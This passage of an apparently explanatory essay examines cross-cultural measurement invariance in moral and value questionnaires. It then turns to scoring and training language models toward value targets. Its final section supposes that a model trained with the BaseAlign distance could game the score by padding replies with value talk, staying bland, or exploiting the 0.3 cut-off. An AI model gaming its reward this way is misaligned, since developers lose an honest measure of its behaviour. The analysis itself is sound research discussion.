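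De Buck and Pauwels also conclude that the short form's loadings differ between men and women, even with only three factors, but the evidence for this is weaker. They relied on a significance test, which can detect very small differences in a large sample, and the CFI rose slightly, from 0.702 to 0.720, when they forced the loadings to be equal. A CFI of 0.702 is also a poor fit, so there was not much of a structure to compare.

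### Disagreement about the five factors

Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, reach a more favourable conclusion with the same 20 items. Using data from 30 societies, they found the five-factor structure in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures but with different loadings, which is configural invariance without metric invariance.

Doğruyol and his co-authors' result conflicts with Iurino and Saucier's less than the paper's title suggests. They compared two large blocks of societies, and a structure can fit a block as a whole while fitting some of its members badly. Atari and colleagues object to dividing societies into two blocks, since societies differ from the West by degrees. Even if the five factors are present everywhere, unequal loadings mean that a one-point difference in loyalty scores doesn't reflect the same difference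 in concern for loyalty in both blocks. So neither Doğruyol's study nor Iurino and Saucier's supports ranking countries by their MFQ-1 averages.

Direct comparisons of two countries are rare. In a separate study, Atari, Graham and Dehghani compared Iran with the United States and found that the MFQ-1 failed at all three levels. They also had trouble translating some items, including one about calling acts wrong because they are "unnatural". *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, finds limited evidence for the questionnaire's structure outside the West.

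Invariance can also fail within a country. Davis and colleagues (2016) compared Black and White college students in the United States, testing each foundation separately. The loadings were equal, but the intercepts were not. A difference in average purity scores between the two groups might therefore come from how they read the items, even though they answered in the same language. The second premise would still need checking even if Marta's assistant served only Americans.

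Nilsson (2023) carried out a much broader test within one country, using the full 30-item MFQ-1 and a representative sample of 2,282 Swedish adults. He compared groups by sex, age, education, income, religiosity, political position and party preference. All three levels of invariance held acceptably in most comparisons. The main exceptions were these:

- The model fit badly when the comparison included people with very low incomes (120 people) or very little education (149). People on the far left (138) also fit it worse than others did.
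- Intercepts differed slightly between education groups, and between men and women in the five-factor version. The CFI fell by 0.011 or 0.012, just over the limit.
- When Nilsson added items about liberty, which 607 of the participants had answered, the intercepts differed clearly between left and right. The CFI fell by about 0.03.

The apparent difference in how groups used the liberty scale was at least partly due to a missing dimension. Nilsson first treated liberty as one factor. When he used a more detailed model that distinguished between freedom from government and freedom in how one lives, the fall in the CFI shrank to 0.008, within the usual limit. People on the left and right can reach the same overall liberty score by different routes, for example if one wants lower taxes and the other wants fewer rules about sex and drugs.

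Sweden is secular, rich and relatively egalitarian, so its subgroups may be easier to compare than whole countries. Atari, Lai and Dehghani compared men and women in 67 countries and found that loadings were invariant in 96–99% of cases, but intercepts were invariant in only 55–86%. The later questionnaire's problems are also with its intercepts.

### What the MFQ-2 repaired

The MFQ-2 is closer to what Iurino and Saucier recommended. Atari and colleagues chose its items using answers from India, Iran, Ecuador and China as well as the United States, before surveying 19 more countries. They also randomized the question order in that survey.

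"Morality Beyond the WEIRD" tests configural invariance by fitting the six-factor model to all 19 countries at once. It calls the result strong evidence, which is generous given a CFI of only 0.896, although two other common measures of fit were within their limits. The result is still a clear improvement on the MFQ-1 short form, whose original model didn't run properly in any country in Iurino and Saucier's first set.

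Atari and colleagues then used a newer technique called alignment, which looks for approximate invariance instead of forcing all the loadings and intercepts to be equal. With six items per foundation and 19 countries, each foundation has 114 intercepts, and it would be surprising if none of them differed between countries.

Alignment starts from the configural model, in which every country has its own loadings and intercepts. At this stage, a country's average latent score is arbitrary. If a researcher raises everyone's latent score by an amount $\delta$ and lowers each intercept by $\lambda_j\delta$, the predicted answers don't change:

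$$(\tau_j - \lambda_j\delta) + \lambda_j(f + \delta) = \tau_j + \lambda_j f.$$

A researcher can likewise trade off the spread of latent scores against the loadings. The software uses these trade-offs to choose the averages and spreads that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across countries. It favours a few large differences over many medium-sized ones.

For example, suppose that all six items for a foundation have loadings of 1. People in country B answer half a point higher than people in country A on five of the items, and 1.5 points higher on the sixth. The difference in their average scores is 4/6, or about 0.67. If B's latent average is 0.67 higher, all six intercepts differ between the countries. If it is 0.5 higher, five intercepts match and the sixth differs by one point. The alignment method selects 0.5, on the assumption that one large intercept difference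 is more likely than six smaller ones.

The method's developers suggest that its estimates of group averages can be trusted if no more than 25% of the loadings and intercepts differ between groups. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages that Atari and colleagues report.

| Foundation | Intercepts that differ (out of 114) | Share of intercepts | Share of loadings |
|---|---|---|---|
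| Care | 6 | 5.3% | 0% |
| Proportionality | 13 | 11.4% | 0% |
| Authority | 19 | 16.7% | 0% |
| Equality | 25 | 21.9% | 0% |
| Loyalty | 28 | 24.6% | 0% |
| Purity | 45 | 39.5% | 2.6% |

The most encouraging result is that almost all the loadings were invariant across countries, whereas on the MFQ-1 they had differed between WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies and between Iran and the United States. A researcher can therefore be fairly confident that the same increase in concern for authority raises Kenyans' and Belgians' scores by about the same amount. However, the national samples were small, so modest differences may have gone unnoticed.

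The intercepts give weaker support for comparing scores across countries. Care is comfortably within the limit on deviating intercepts, but one more would have put loyalty over it, and purity exceeds it. This matters for purity because it also shows some of the largest gaps between countries, and its scores rise most clearly with cultural distance from the United States.

Atari and colleagues compare averages for all six foundations anyway, because the alignment method is designed to give reliable averages despite some non-invariance and five foundations meet the 25% limit. They advise caution about purity. They could also cite a second statistic, which measures how invariant the intercepts are overall and has a maximum of 1. It was 0.989 for purity, so many of the 45 differences may be small.

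They attribute purity's problems mostly to Argentina, where all six intercepts differed, and Chile, where four did. But those ten are less than a quarter of the 45 intercepts that differed. If both countries were left out and nothing else changed, 35 of the remaining 102 intercepts (34%) would still differ. Translation is unlikely to be the main problem in Argentina and Chile, because Colombians, Mexicans and Peruvians answered in Spanish too.

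The least consistent purity item, which states that the human body should be treated like a temple that houses something sacred, accounts for ten of the deviations. In the pooled data, it loads 0.37 on authority and only 0.21 on purity. A plausible reason is that some respondents read it as close to religious teaching and others as a figure of speech about healthy living, though Atari and colleagues say only that people in different populations may respond to it differently.

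Even where alignment works, it corrects only the estimated latent averages. The country averages that Atari and colleagues publish, such as Nigeria's 4.21 for authority, are on the 1-to-5 answer scale and appear to be ordinary averages of people's ratings. A developer who copies such a figure into a value target also copies the effect of any odd intercepts.

### Newer studies of the MFQ-2

Most later work tests the questionnaire in one country at a time. *Proportionality as a predictor of utilitarian sacrifices* (Cantarero, Wnęk and colleagues, 2026) reports an acceptable fit for the six factors among 765 Poles. *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2* (Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández, 2026) reports adequate reliability in four Spanish studies. These results are useful for comparing people within each country. They don't show whether a score of 4 means the same thing in Poland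 and Spain, which would require a joint analysis of both sets of answers.

*Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, a study of trainee teachers in Ghana, tested invariance between men and women. Even strict invariance held, with the CFI never falling by more than 0.006, so the women's slightly higher average on care probably isn't a product of the questions. Purity was again the weak point. Its omega coefficient was 0.55, whereas the lowest value in the 19 countries of Atari and colleagues was 0.73, in Japan. At that reliability, much of the difference between two Ghanaian teachers' purity scores is noise, whatever the intercepts are. The study mentions language as one possible cause, since the teachers answered in English, which is an official language of Ghana but may not be the one they usually use to discuss chastity or the sacred.

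Musa, Müller and Hopp published the protocol for a German test, *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, in March 2026, before collecting any data. They aim to recruit about 1,200 people, and they single out purity and loyalty as foundations that may mean less to people in a secular country. They will also test whether loyalty to one's group and loyalty to one's country should be separate. Their analysis plan describes the MFQ-2 as having a seven-point answer scale, but the published questionnaire has five points. If Germans do answer on seven points, researchers will have to convert their raw scores before comparing them with Polish or Nigerian ones.

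Researchers can also compare people within each country, which avoids comparing countries' averages on the foundations. Trager and Atari (2025), in *The immorality of too much money*, asked 4,351 people in the same 19 countries and the United States whether it is wrong to have too much money. To see which foundations went with condemning great wealth, they measured each person's scores relative to the average in that person's country. People one standard deviation higher on equality condemned great wealth about a third of a standard deviation more strongly. A purity intercept that is too high in Argentina raises every Argentine's score by the same amount, so subtracting the Argentine average removes the error. This approach still needs loadings that are roughly equal across countries, which the MFQ-2 seems to have.

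## Whether unequal measurement disqualifies a value target

By the usual rule, researchers can't compare countries on purity because too many of the MFQ-2's purity intercepts differ between countries, and loyalty only just passes. Some researchers reject the rule because they think tests of measurement invariance rule out useful questionnaires. If they are right, a developer might still be able to use a country's purity score.

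### Whether the answer scale causes the failures

The political scientist Christian Welzel and three co-authors argued in 2021 that failed invariance tests often have little to do with how people understand the questions. *Against the Mainstream* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2023) defends this claim against two groups of critics. It describes non-invariance as an arithmetic artefact that appears when groups with very different averages answer on a scale with fixed ends.

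Suppose an item has an intercept of 1.0 and a loading of 0.8 in two countries, on a scale from 1 to 5. In one country, latent scores run from 2 to 4, so answers run from 2.6 to 4.2. In the other, latent scores run from 4.5 to 6.5. Someone at 4.5 answers 4.6, and everyone at 5 or above answers 5, the top of the scale. The answer rises by only 0.4 over those two points of latent score, so the loading looks like 0.2 instead of 0.8. The item fails the test even though people in both countries read it the same way.

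*The Mismeasure of Culture* (Kusano et al., 2025) found this pattern in a 30-country survey on whether people consider their society fair and legitimate. In Serbia, Lebanon, Greece and three other countries, most people said it was not. Their answers varied little, and the factor model fit them poorly. Scalar invariance was acceptable only in a group of six countries, including the United States and Denmark, where answers were very mixed.

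The ceiling explanation fits the MFQ-2 only in part. A ceiling should affect the loadings as well as the intercepts, but almost all the MFQ-2's loadings were equal. It should also affect the intercepts for care, since Egypt's average of 4.38 is close to the top of the scale, but care had the fewest deviating intercepts of any foundation.

Welzel also claims that a questionnaire can fail the tests and still be informative. Replying to an earlier critic in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel (2016) complained that scholars reject measures whose items do not cohere, even when the scores correlate strongly with the things they should. Welzel and Inglehart (2015) argue in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that the items in a measure of, for example, "emancipative values", which emphasize personal freedom, may not converge at all among individuals even when the country averages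 correlate strongly with other variables.

### The replies

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answer that some factor models are made for ordered answers. Such a model treats a 5 as anything above a threshold, so it allows for many people at the top of the scale. This weakens the claim that fixed scales make non-invariance unavoidable. But Kusano and colleagues used an estimation method common for ordered answers, and their model still fit badly in the countries with the most uniform opinions. When nearly everyone ticks the same box, the data contain little information about how the items relate.

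The two sides also disagree about what a score is. The factor model assumes that a concern causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. Welzel and his colleagues prefer to treat a score as the sum of its parts. In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt (2025) gives the example of a survey that adds up someone's drinks, which it can do whether or not people who drink more beer also drink more wine. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's group gives too little theoretical reason to think of values this way. The MFQ-2 belongs to the factor tradition, since its designers chose items partly for their loadings. A developer could still treat its authority score as a sum, but the score would then describe six opinions rather than a concern behind them. It would be a weaker basis for advice on anything the six statements don't mention, such as Marta's father.

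Meuleman and colleagues' remaining objection is that links to other variables can't replace invariance tests, because correlating country averages already assumes they are comparable.

### A test based on outside evidence

Kusano and colleagues trace invariance testing to disputes over intelligence tests. Psychologists wanted to select students and employees fairly, so they treated group differences in how a test worked as a bias to remove. Kusano and colleagues think researchers who compare cultures rarely need invariance, because they want to study many of those differences. They propose that these researchers instead test the country averages by stating in advance what the averages should correlate with, taking those variables from independent sources, and checking whether the correlations appear after allowing for differences between the samples.

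In Kusano and colleagues' data, a country's average belief that society is fair correlated at 0.60 with the World Bank's indicators of good government. Kusano and colleagues also tried alignment, the method used for the MFQ-2, which flagged 52% of the loadings and intercepts as unequal. Correcting for these shrank the standard deviation of the country scores from 0.70 to 0.14 and weakened their correlations with two of the three outside measures. They take the weaker correlations as a sign that the correction removed real differences. That is plausible, but with only 30 countries, a correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8.

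A commentary on their paper, *The mismeasure of comparability*, reports simulations in which unequal intercepts weakened or inflated the correlations, depending on whether the bias ran in the expected direction. Purity could be an example of inflation. Suppose people in religious countries agree with the MFQ-2's temple statement because it sounds like religious teaching. This raises their purity scores and the correlation between purity and religiosity, which a researcher might then cite as evidence that the scores are sound. Fischer, Poortinga and colleagues (2023) make the same point with simulations and survey data in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, although they agree with Welzel that factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions.

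Sometimes the dispute is about what counts as bias. Kusano and colleagues describe a survey item on accepting homosexuality, which an overwhelming majority of Libyans reject. Fischer's group considers the item biased there, because Libya criminalizes same-sex relationships and people may be unwilling to approve of a crime in a survey. Welzel's group considers the law part of the culture the survey is meant to describe. Statistics can't settle this disagreement. A developer who sets a profile for Libya has to decide whether the assistant should reflect what Libyans say under that law or what they would say without it.

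The outside test can also miss errors that matter for a value target. Adding half a point to every country's average would leave the correlations unchanged, and one badly wrong country may hardly affect them. In Kusano and colleagues' data, India had a high average despite doing poorly on the outside measures, yet most of the correlations still held. That may be enough for a researcher, but a developer setting a target for India needs the Indian figure to be right.

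### When simple averages are good enough

Bratt takes a middle position, which he calls pragmatic. He used European Social Survey data from 2002 to 2024, in which 546,954 people in 39 countries answered questions about their trust in other people and in political institutions. He scored each country in two ways, by averaging three questions and by using alignment to allow for unequal loadings and intercepts. Within each round of the survey, the two sets of country scores correlated at 0.983 or higher, so the correction made almost no difference to how countries compared. The equivalent correlation in Kusano and colleagues' data was only 0.44. Whether unequal measurement distorts the averages therefore depends on the questionnaire, and a developer would have to check. Even in the trust data, the two methods gave noticeably different trends in political trust for Belgium, with a correlation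 of 0.79.

Bratt also shows that a questionnaire can pass the test even when its scores aren't comparable. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviews with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust in those countries was much lower than in the rounds before and after, probably because people give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer. Yet for political trust, alignment flagged only 18% of parameters in that round, compared with 27% in the previous round and 23% in the next. This is a clear counterexample to the claim, which Bratt quotes from a 2023 review, that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared".

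He would keep invariance tests as one check among several. He recommends simple averages only for describing groups, partly because they understate uncertainty, and advises against relying on them when analyzing individuals.

### How the Schwartz questionnaires fare

The Schwartz questionnaires have much the same weakness as the MFQ-2. Their loadings tend to match across countries, but their intercepts often don't.

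The 21 portraits in the European Social Survey distinguish only seven of the ten values. Researchers had to merge some neighbouring pairs, and they then found metric but not scalar invariance, according to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*. The 40-item version did better in a smaller comparison. Among 1,204 people in Poland and Germany, Cieciuch and Davidov found partial scalar invariance for every value except stimulation. (Partial means that some of a value's intercepts were equal, which many researchers accept as enough for comparing averages.)

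The Revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) has had a much larger test. It measures each of the 19 values in Schwartz's later theory with three portraits. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, analysed answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions. Native speakers translated the portraits and had them translated back into English, and Schwartz commented on each version until he was satisfied.

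Fifteen of the 19 values were reliable in the vast majority of groups, and two more were reliable in most. Almost all the values showed configural and metric invariance. Schwartz and Cieciuch plotted the values so that closely related ones lay near each other, and across the groups the 19 fell in exactly the predicted order around the circle. They did not expect scalar invariance, which researchers rarely achieve with so many groups. They warn that comparisons of averages can be biased without it.

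This is strong support for the circle, though the standards were fairly lenient. Schwartz and Cieciuch accepted a CFI of 0.90 and a reliability of 0.60. They also tested neighbouring values in four separate models, one for each broad section of the circle, so the tests provide little evidence on whether an item also reflects a value on the opposite side.

They write that metric invariance allows researchers to compare the correlates of values and their order of importance across cultures. The claim about order of importance seems too strong. Suppose two people in different countries both have a latent score of 4.0 for tradition and 3.8 for benevolence. If a milder translation raises benevolence answers by half a point in one country, the person there will appear to put benevolence first, while the other person will appear to put tradition first. This can happen even when the loadings are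 identical in both countries.

The samples are another reason not to copy country averages from this study into value targets. Each research team recruited its own participants, and their average age was 19 in Costa Rica and 46 in South Africa. A difference between those two countries' averages could easily be due to age.

### What centring repairs and what it leaves

Centring, which Schwartz recommends for most comparisons, removes one source of unequal intercepts. If a person adds the same amount $b$ to every rating, their score for a value is $v + b$ and their average over all values is $\bar{v} + b$. Subtracting one from the other gives

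$$(v + b) - (\bar{v} + b) = v - \bar{v},$$

and $b$ disappears. This takes care of people, or whole countries, who rate everything a little high or a little low.

Centring doesn't help when only some items are affected. If a translation raises all of a person's answers for one of ten values by 0.6, their average rises by 0.06, so the centred score for that value is still 0.54 too high and the other nine are now 0.06 too low. Centring also doesn't correct for a preference for the ends of the scale. Someone who rates one value 6 and another 1 may have much the same priorities as someone who rates them 4 and 3, but the gap between the centred scores is five points for the first person and one for the second.

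Centring also discards each person's average rating, which may be informative. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, suggest that a high average partly reflects how far a person is guided by values. Among respondents to the 2012 European Social Survey, the average rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life. Self-direction correlated with that sense of direction at 0.23 using raw scores and 0.11 using centred ones. However, Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, argues that the correction is tied to how researchers define values, and his simulation found that centring gave more accurate scores under some conditions. If a value is defined as a priority relative to other values, the centred score is the right one.

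That reasoning is harder to apply to moral foundations. Centring MFQ-2 scores would remove any Japanese habit of answering cautiously. But if Japanese people really care less about most of the foundations than Egyptians do, centring would remove that difference too.

### Four uses of a profile

How much invariance a developer needs depends on how the scores will be used. The table shows what the strict view requires and how far the critics' arguments relax that requirement.

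| Use | Level of invariance needed | What the critics' arguments change |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking one person's own priorities | Configural: the items must belong to the intended values in that person's group | Nothing |
| Comparing two people in one country | Scalar, between the groups within the country that they come from | Very little, since the arguments concern averages |
| Setting one profile per country | Scalar, at least approximately | Links to outside evidence may be enough |
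| Pooling profiles worldwide | Scalar, at least approximately, in every country included | Outside evidence can support the country averages, but not the pooled level |

Ranking one person's priorities involves no comparison between groups, so it can work even when loadings and intercepts are unequal. Centring doesn't affect the ranking either, because subtracting the same number from all of Marta's scores leaves their order unchanged. But her scores of 4.2 on care and 3.8 on proportionality put care first only if the two sets of statements are equally easy to agree with, which invariance tests don't examine. Hardly anyone would deny that caring for people who have suffered is a virtue, while many people would hesitate to say that the hardworking should end up with more money. Her lower score on proportionality might still be unusually high for her country.

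Translation matters less when we compare two people in one country, but they may differ in sex, education, religion or first language, and the items have to work the same way across those groups. The MFQ-1 mostly met this condition in Sweden but failed it for purity among Black and White American students. Random error is also a bigger problem for individual scores than for averages. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.85, two people with equal latent scores will differ by more than 0.38 about a third of the time. Centring may help if the two people differ only in their rating habits.

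The critics' arguments are most useful for setting one profile per country, because averaging over many people cancels out much of the random error and outside evidence can support the averages. But each country's profile still has to be accurate, and a correlation across countries doesn't guarantee that. A country profile also doesn't describe any particular user. If a measure coheres among countries but not among individuals, as Welzel and Inglehart say can happen, an assistant set to Nigeria's average may suit few Nigerians.

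**Pooling profiles worldwide.** A country's error affects the world average in proportion to its share of the respondents. If a country with a fifth of the respondents scores 0.6 too high on authority, that error raises the world average by only 0.12. But errors in the same direction across many countries don't cancel out, and there is no other world average to compare this one with. Pooling for other purposes may require less invariance. For example, a researcher needs only metric invariance to estimate how strongly authority is associated with religiosity within countries.

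### Whether personalization needs the strict standard

If invariance matters most for decisions about individuals, as the critics' arguments seem to suggest, personalized AI should have to meet the strict standard even if the critics are right about countries. A personalized assistant relies on a single user's scores. This is an inference, not a finding of any of the papers above. Kusano and colleagues accept that invariance is needed when the purpose is to select individuals. Welzel and Inglehart defend measures whose items may not converge among individuals at all, and Bratt warns against using simple averages at the individual level.

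One objection is that personalization differs from selection. An employer who uses a biased test gives one candidate a job at another's expense, whereas Marta's assistant takes nothing from anyone else. She can also see her target and change it, which a rejected candidate can't do. If the assistant uses only the order of her scores, it never compares her with other people.

These differences limit the inference, but they don't defeat it. A system that uses the same rule to turn everyone's scores into behaviour implicitly compares its users. Two people who care equally about authority can score differently because one read a milder translation. If a higher score makes the advice more deferential, the translation alone will change the advice they get. The person with the higher score could correct the target, but only after noticing the problem, and slightly too much deference may be hard to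 notice. The problem would be more serious if a company hid the scores from users or used them to decide what each user was allowed to see.

A developer could rely less on the questionnaire by treating its scores as a starting point. Marta might read two or three pieces of sample advice, say which is closest to her own view, and let the assistant adjust. The exact meaning of her 4.5 would then matter much less, because her choice would correct for an intercept that was too high.

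## Placing people, models and targets on one scale

Marta's authority score of 4.5 comes from six boxes she ticked. Her assistant has no score until someone derives one from its text, and a target is useful only if its numbers mean the same thing for both. The third premise is that people and models can share one scale. Testing it means looking at how researchers measure a model's current values, how they choose target numbers, and what the distance between the two means.

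### Giving a model a social survey

The most direct method is to give a model a survey written for people and score its answers the same way. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 106 models, using 242 World Values Survey questions on religion, politics, economics and social life. About 95,000 people had answered the same survey between 2017 and 2022.

Each model answered every question with each of 625 backgrounds, short descriptions of a situation that varied in economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. That makes 151,250 queries per model and about 16 million across all models. Zhang and colleagues report 31.8 million, which would fit if each query ran twice, once for a direct answer and once with step-by-step reasoning.

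The survey wasn't written to measure the ten Schwartz values, so annotators decided which values each question bears on. A question has a weight of +1 for a value if a high answer supports it, -1 if a high answer counts against it, and 0 if the two are unrelated. A model's score on value $d$ is then

$$v_d = \sum_q w_{qd} \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,\phi_d(a),$$

where $w_{qd}$ is the weight of question $q$, $P(a \mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$, and $\phi_d(a)$ turns the answer into a number.

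An invented question on whether children should learn obedience has a weight of +1 for conformity and -1 for self-direction. A model agrees with probability 0.7 (counted as 1), is neutral with probability 0.2 (counted as 0.5) and disagrees with probability 0.1 (counted as 0). Its average answer is 0.8, so the question adds 0.8 to its conformity score and subtracts 0.8 from its self-direction score.

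The ten scores place each model in the same space as the survey's respondents. The table shows how far some models were from the average of all respondents, and which value each model scored highest on.

| | Distance from the human average | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 | Hedonism |
| *Typical distance among people* | *0.527* | |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 | Universalism |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | Achievement |
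| Llama 3 8B | 0.890 | Achievement |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | Stimulation |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.079 | Stimulation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | Universalism |

The ten open models that Zhang and colleagues list average 0.752, and the twelve closed ones average about 0.95, although the paper's own figure for the closed models is 0.984. Nine of the closed models most resembled the rarest of the survey's five types of people. This type makes up about 10% of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

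In these results, models don't move steadily away from people as they grow. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the distance is 0.696 with 3 billion parameters, 0.909 with 7 billion and 0.766 with 14 billion. GPT-5 is closer to the human average than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A model's score is also an average over thousands of answers, so it is fairer to compare it with a country's average than with a single person. Zhang and colleagues also make this comparison, using a distance that reflects both the average and the spread of the answers. The two most different groups of people were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that even from their closest country. Differences in the averages accounted for about 92% of the squared distance. If the scores can be trusted, the models differ from every country in the survey.

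Their other main claim, that models have a narrower range of values than people, is weaker. Eleven of 21 models varied less than any national population, but this compares one system's answers across different situations with differences between people. One Peruvian who answered the survey 625 times would presumably also vary less than the population of Peru.

### Whether a question works the same way in a model

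These comparisons assume measurement invariance between people and models, meaning that a question measures the same thing in both. If developers have trained a model to avoid strong opinions, all its answers may move towards the middle of the scale, which would make its intercepts and loadings differ from a person's. The method of Zhang and colleagues uses annotators' weights instead of loadings and sets them to be the same for people and models, so its scores can't be used to tell whether the questions work differently for the two groups.

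The two groups also answered under different conditions, since the models were given 625 invented situations to consider and the people in the survey were given none. Backgrounds about social norms significantly changed the models' scores on eight of the ten values, and backgrounds about hierarchy changed six. Step-by-step reasoning mattered much less, and the average shift was at most 0.056 on any value. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that scales designed for people may miss features of a model's values that have no human counterpart.

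A direct test of invariance would give the same items to many people and many models and compare the loadings and intercepts. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined only models, but their results are relevant to the lowest level of invariance, which is whether the same items group together. They distrust questionnaires for both people and AI, so they started from text that models had written.

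1. They collected value-laden text from models and used other models to name the values behind it. After removing near-duplicates, they had 123 values, such as empathy, order and boldness.
2. They wrote one request for advice for each value, usually a dilemma.
3. They put the 123 requests to 33 models, each under 21 different instructions, which gave them 693 "respondents". One instruction was neutral, and the others told the model to answer as an assistant that desires some particular thing, such as an exciting life or obedience to all rules.
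4. A trained model scored every respondent's replies on all 123 values.
5. They looked for groups of values whose scores rose and fell together, and kept five.

| Factor | Some of the values in it |
|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork, equality, democracy |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure, change |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility, prudence |
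| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, achievement, recognition |
| Rationality | Objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic, neutrality |

Risk-taking was negatively correlated with social responsibility, rule-following and rationality, which were positively correlated with one another. Part of this pattern resembles Schwartz's opposition between openness to change and conservation. But on his circle of values, universalism is next to self-direction and close to stimulation, while in the models, equality and democracy were positively correlated with prudence and negatively correlated with adventure.

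Ye and colleagues assigned their 123 values to Schwartz's ten and tested the fit. The CFI was 0.23, and it was 0.56 with his four broader groups. Both are very poor results, since the usual standard is 0.95. They are more striking because 19 of the 21 instructions each asked for one of the values in Schwartz's later theory. If the models had just acted out the theory, it should have fit well.

These results are still weak evidence that models and people organize values differently. Ye and colleagues used a program that compares word meanings to assign each of the 123 values to a Schwartz value, which may explain some of the bad fit. Their own five factors also fit poorly, reaching only 0.68 on the half of the data set aside for testing. The scoring may have created some of the correlations too. In a check on 512 real chatbot conversations, the scoring model linked the average conversation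 to 47.6 of the 123 values. With a count that high, it may be counting empathy, equity and teamwork whenever a reply sounds kind, though Ye and colleagues take the count as a sign that the list is comprehensive.

The measurements were fairly repeatable. Within models, scores from ordinary questions and from questions designed to provoke harmful replies correlated at 0.87 on average. A model's values therefore keep much the same order of priority across different kinds of question, even if the dimensions aren't the ones that describe people.

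### Survey answers and actual replies

A model's value profile can change depending on whether researchers survey the model or score its replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo's three highest values in the survey were stimulation, self-direction and hedonism. Yao and colleagues, who introduced the idea of a ten-dimensional value target, instead scored its replies to 500 provocative questions. In those replies, it scored higher than weaker models on security, conformity, benevolence and universalism.

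The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since a question about buying illegal weapons gives a model little opportunity to express hedonism, and the model versions may have differed. But they show that a profile depends on the situations used to measure it. People's conduct can also differ from their stated values, though a person who fills in a questionnaire at least has a life outside it to report on. A chatbot's conduct consists of its replies, so they are better evidence of what a user will get than its questionnaire answers. Replies may still be a poor guide to how a system that books care homes or moves money will behave, because it can recommend caution in its text and then act carelessly.

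### How Value FULCRA scores a reply

To train a model towards a target, a developer needs to score many thousands of replies automatically. Yao and colleagues built their dataset, Value FULCRA, for this purpose. They took 5,000 model replies, two to each of 2,500 questions that testers had written to provoke unsafe answers.

They then labelled each reply on 58 value items, which they converted into the ten basic values. A label is +1 if the reply clearly supports the value, -1 if it opposes or undermines it, and 0 if there is no obvious connection. GPT-4 labelled every reply five times with differently worded instructions, and the most common label became the final one. Where the five labels disagreed too much, three people with master's degrees in psychology decided. In a check on 200 examples, GPT-4's labels under different instructions agreed with each other about as well as people's labels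 did.

One question is how much hitmen cost. Reply A says that hiring one is illegal, then discusses getting help for anyone in danger. It is labelled +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. Reply B gives a price range. It is labelled +1 for achievement, because it completes the task, and -1 for conformity and security.

Finally, Yao and colleagues trained several language models, called evaluators, to predict the labels, using 80% of the data for training and 10% for the final test. An evaluator takes the definition of one value, the question and the reply, and outputs -1, 0 or 1, so scoring a reply on all ten values requires ten passes. The best evaluator was right 83.2% of the time.

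The average hides large differences between values. The same evaluator was right on 96.3% of the labels for tradition, but only 71.6% for security and 63.0% for benevolence. All five evaluators that Yao and colleagues tested scored between 93% and 96% on stimulation and hedonism, but few replies in the dataset involve these values, so an evaluator could probably do nearly as well by always answering 0. Benevolence is common in the dataset and important in most targets, yet the best evaluator was wrong on more than a third of its labels. A model trained to score well with this evaluator will learn the evaluator's classification of benevolence, which does not always match the labels.

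### Training towards the target

Yao and colleagues call their training method BaseAlign. It starts from a target between -1 and 1 for each value. Their hand-set target is 1 for achievement, security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, and 0 for the other five. The model writes replies to many prompts, the evaluator scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that replies close to the target become more likely. In the version that Ye and colleagues use, training looks for the model settings $\theta$ that achieve

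$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{10} \left|t_i - s_i(p, r)\right|\right],$$

where $t_i$ is the target for value $i$, $s_i(p, r)$ is the evaluator's score for reply $r$ to prompt $p$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over prompts and replies. The distance is the sum of the ten gaps.

The hitman replies show how this works. The last row follows the original method in leaving out any value on which a reply scored between -0.3 and 0.3.

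| | Target | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Security | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| Conformity | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| Benevolence | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Universalism | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the other five | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Distance, all values** | | **2** | **6** |
| **Distance, ignoring scores below 0.3** | | **0** | **4** |

Reply A wins under both rules, but the rules would train different assistants. Without the cut-off, A loses two points for not mentioning achievement or universalism, which have little to do with the question. A plain soup recipe would also be five points from the target because it scores 0 on everything. The model could then improve its score by adding remarks about food safety and world hunger.

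The cut-off prevents this by counting only the values that a reply expresses. But a reply that expresses no values has a distance of zero, so a model could get a perfect score by being bland. The cut-off also causes a jump in the distance at 0.3. With a target of 1, a reply that scores 0.31 on universalism adds 0.69 to the distance, while one that scores 0.29 adds nothing. A model just above the cut-off that can't easily become much more universalist can therefore reduce its distance by becoming slightly less universalist.

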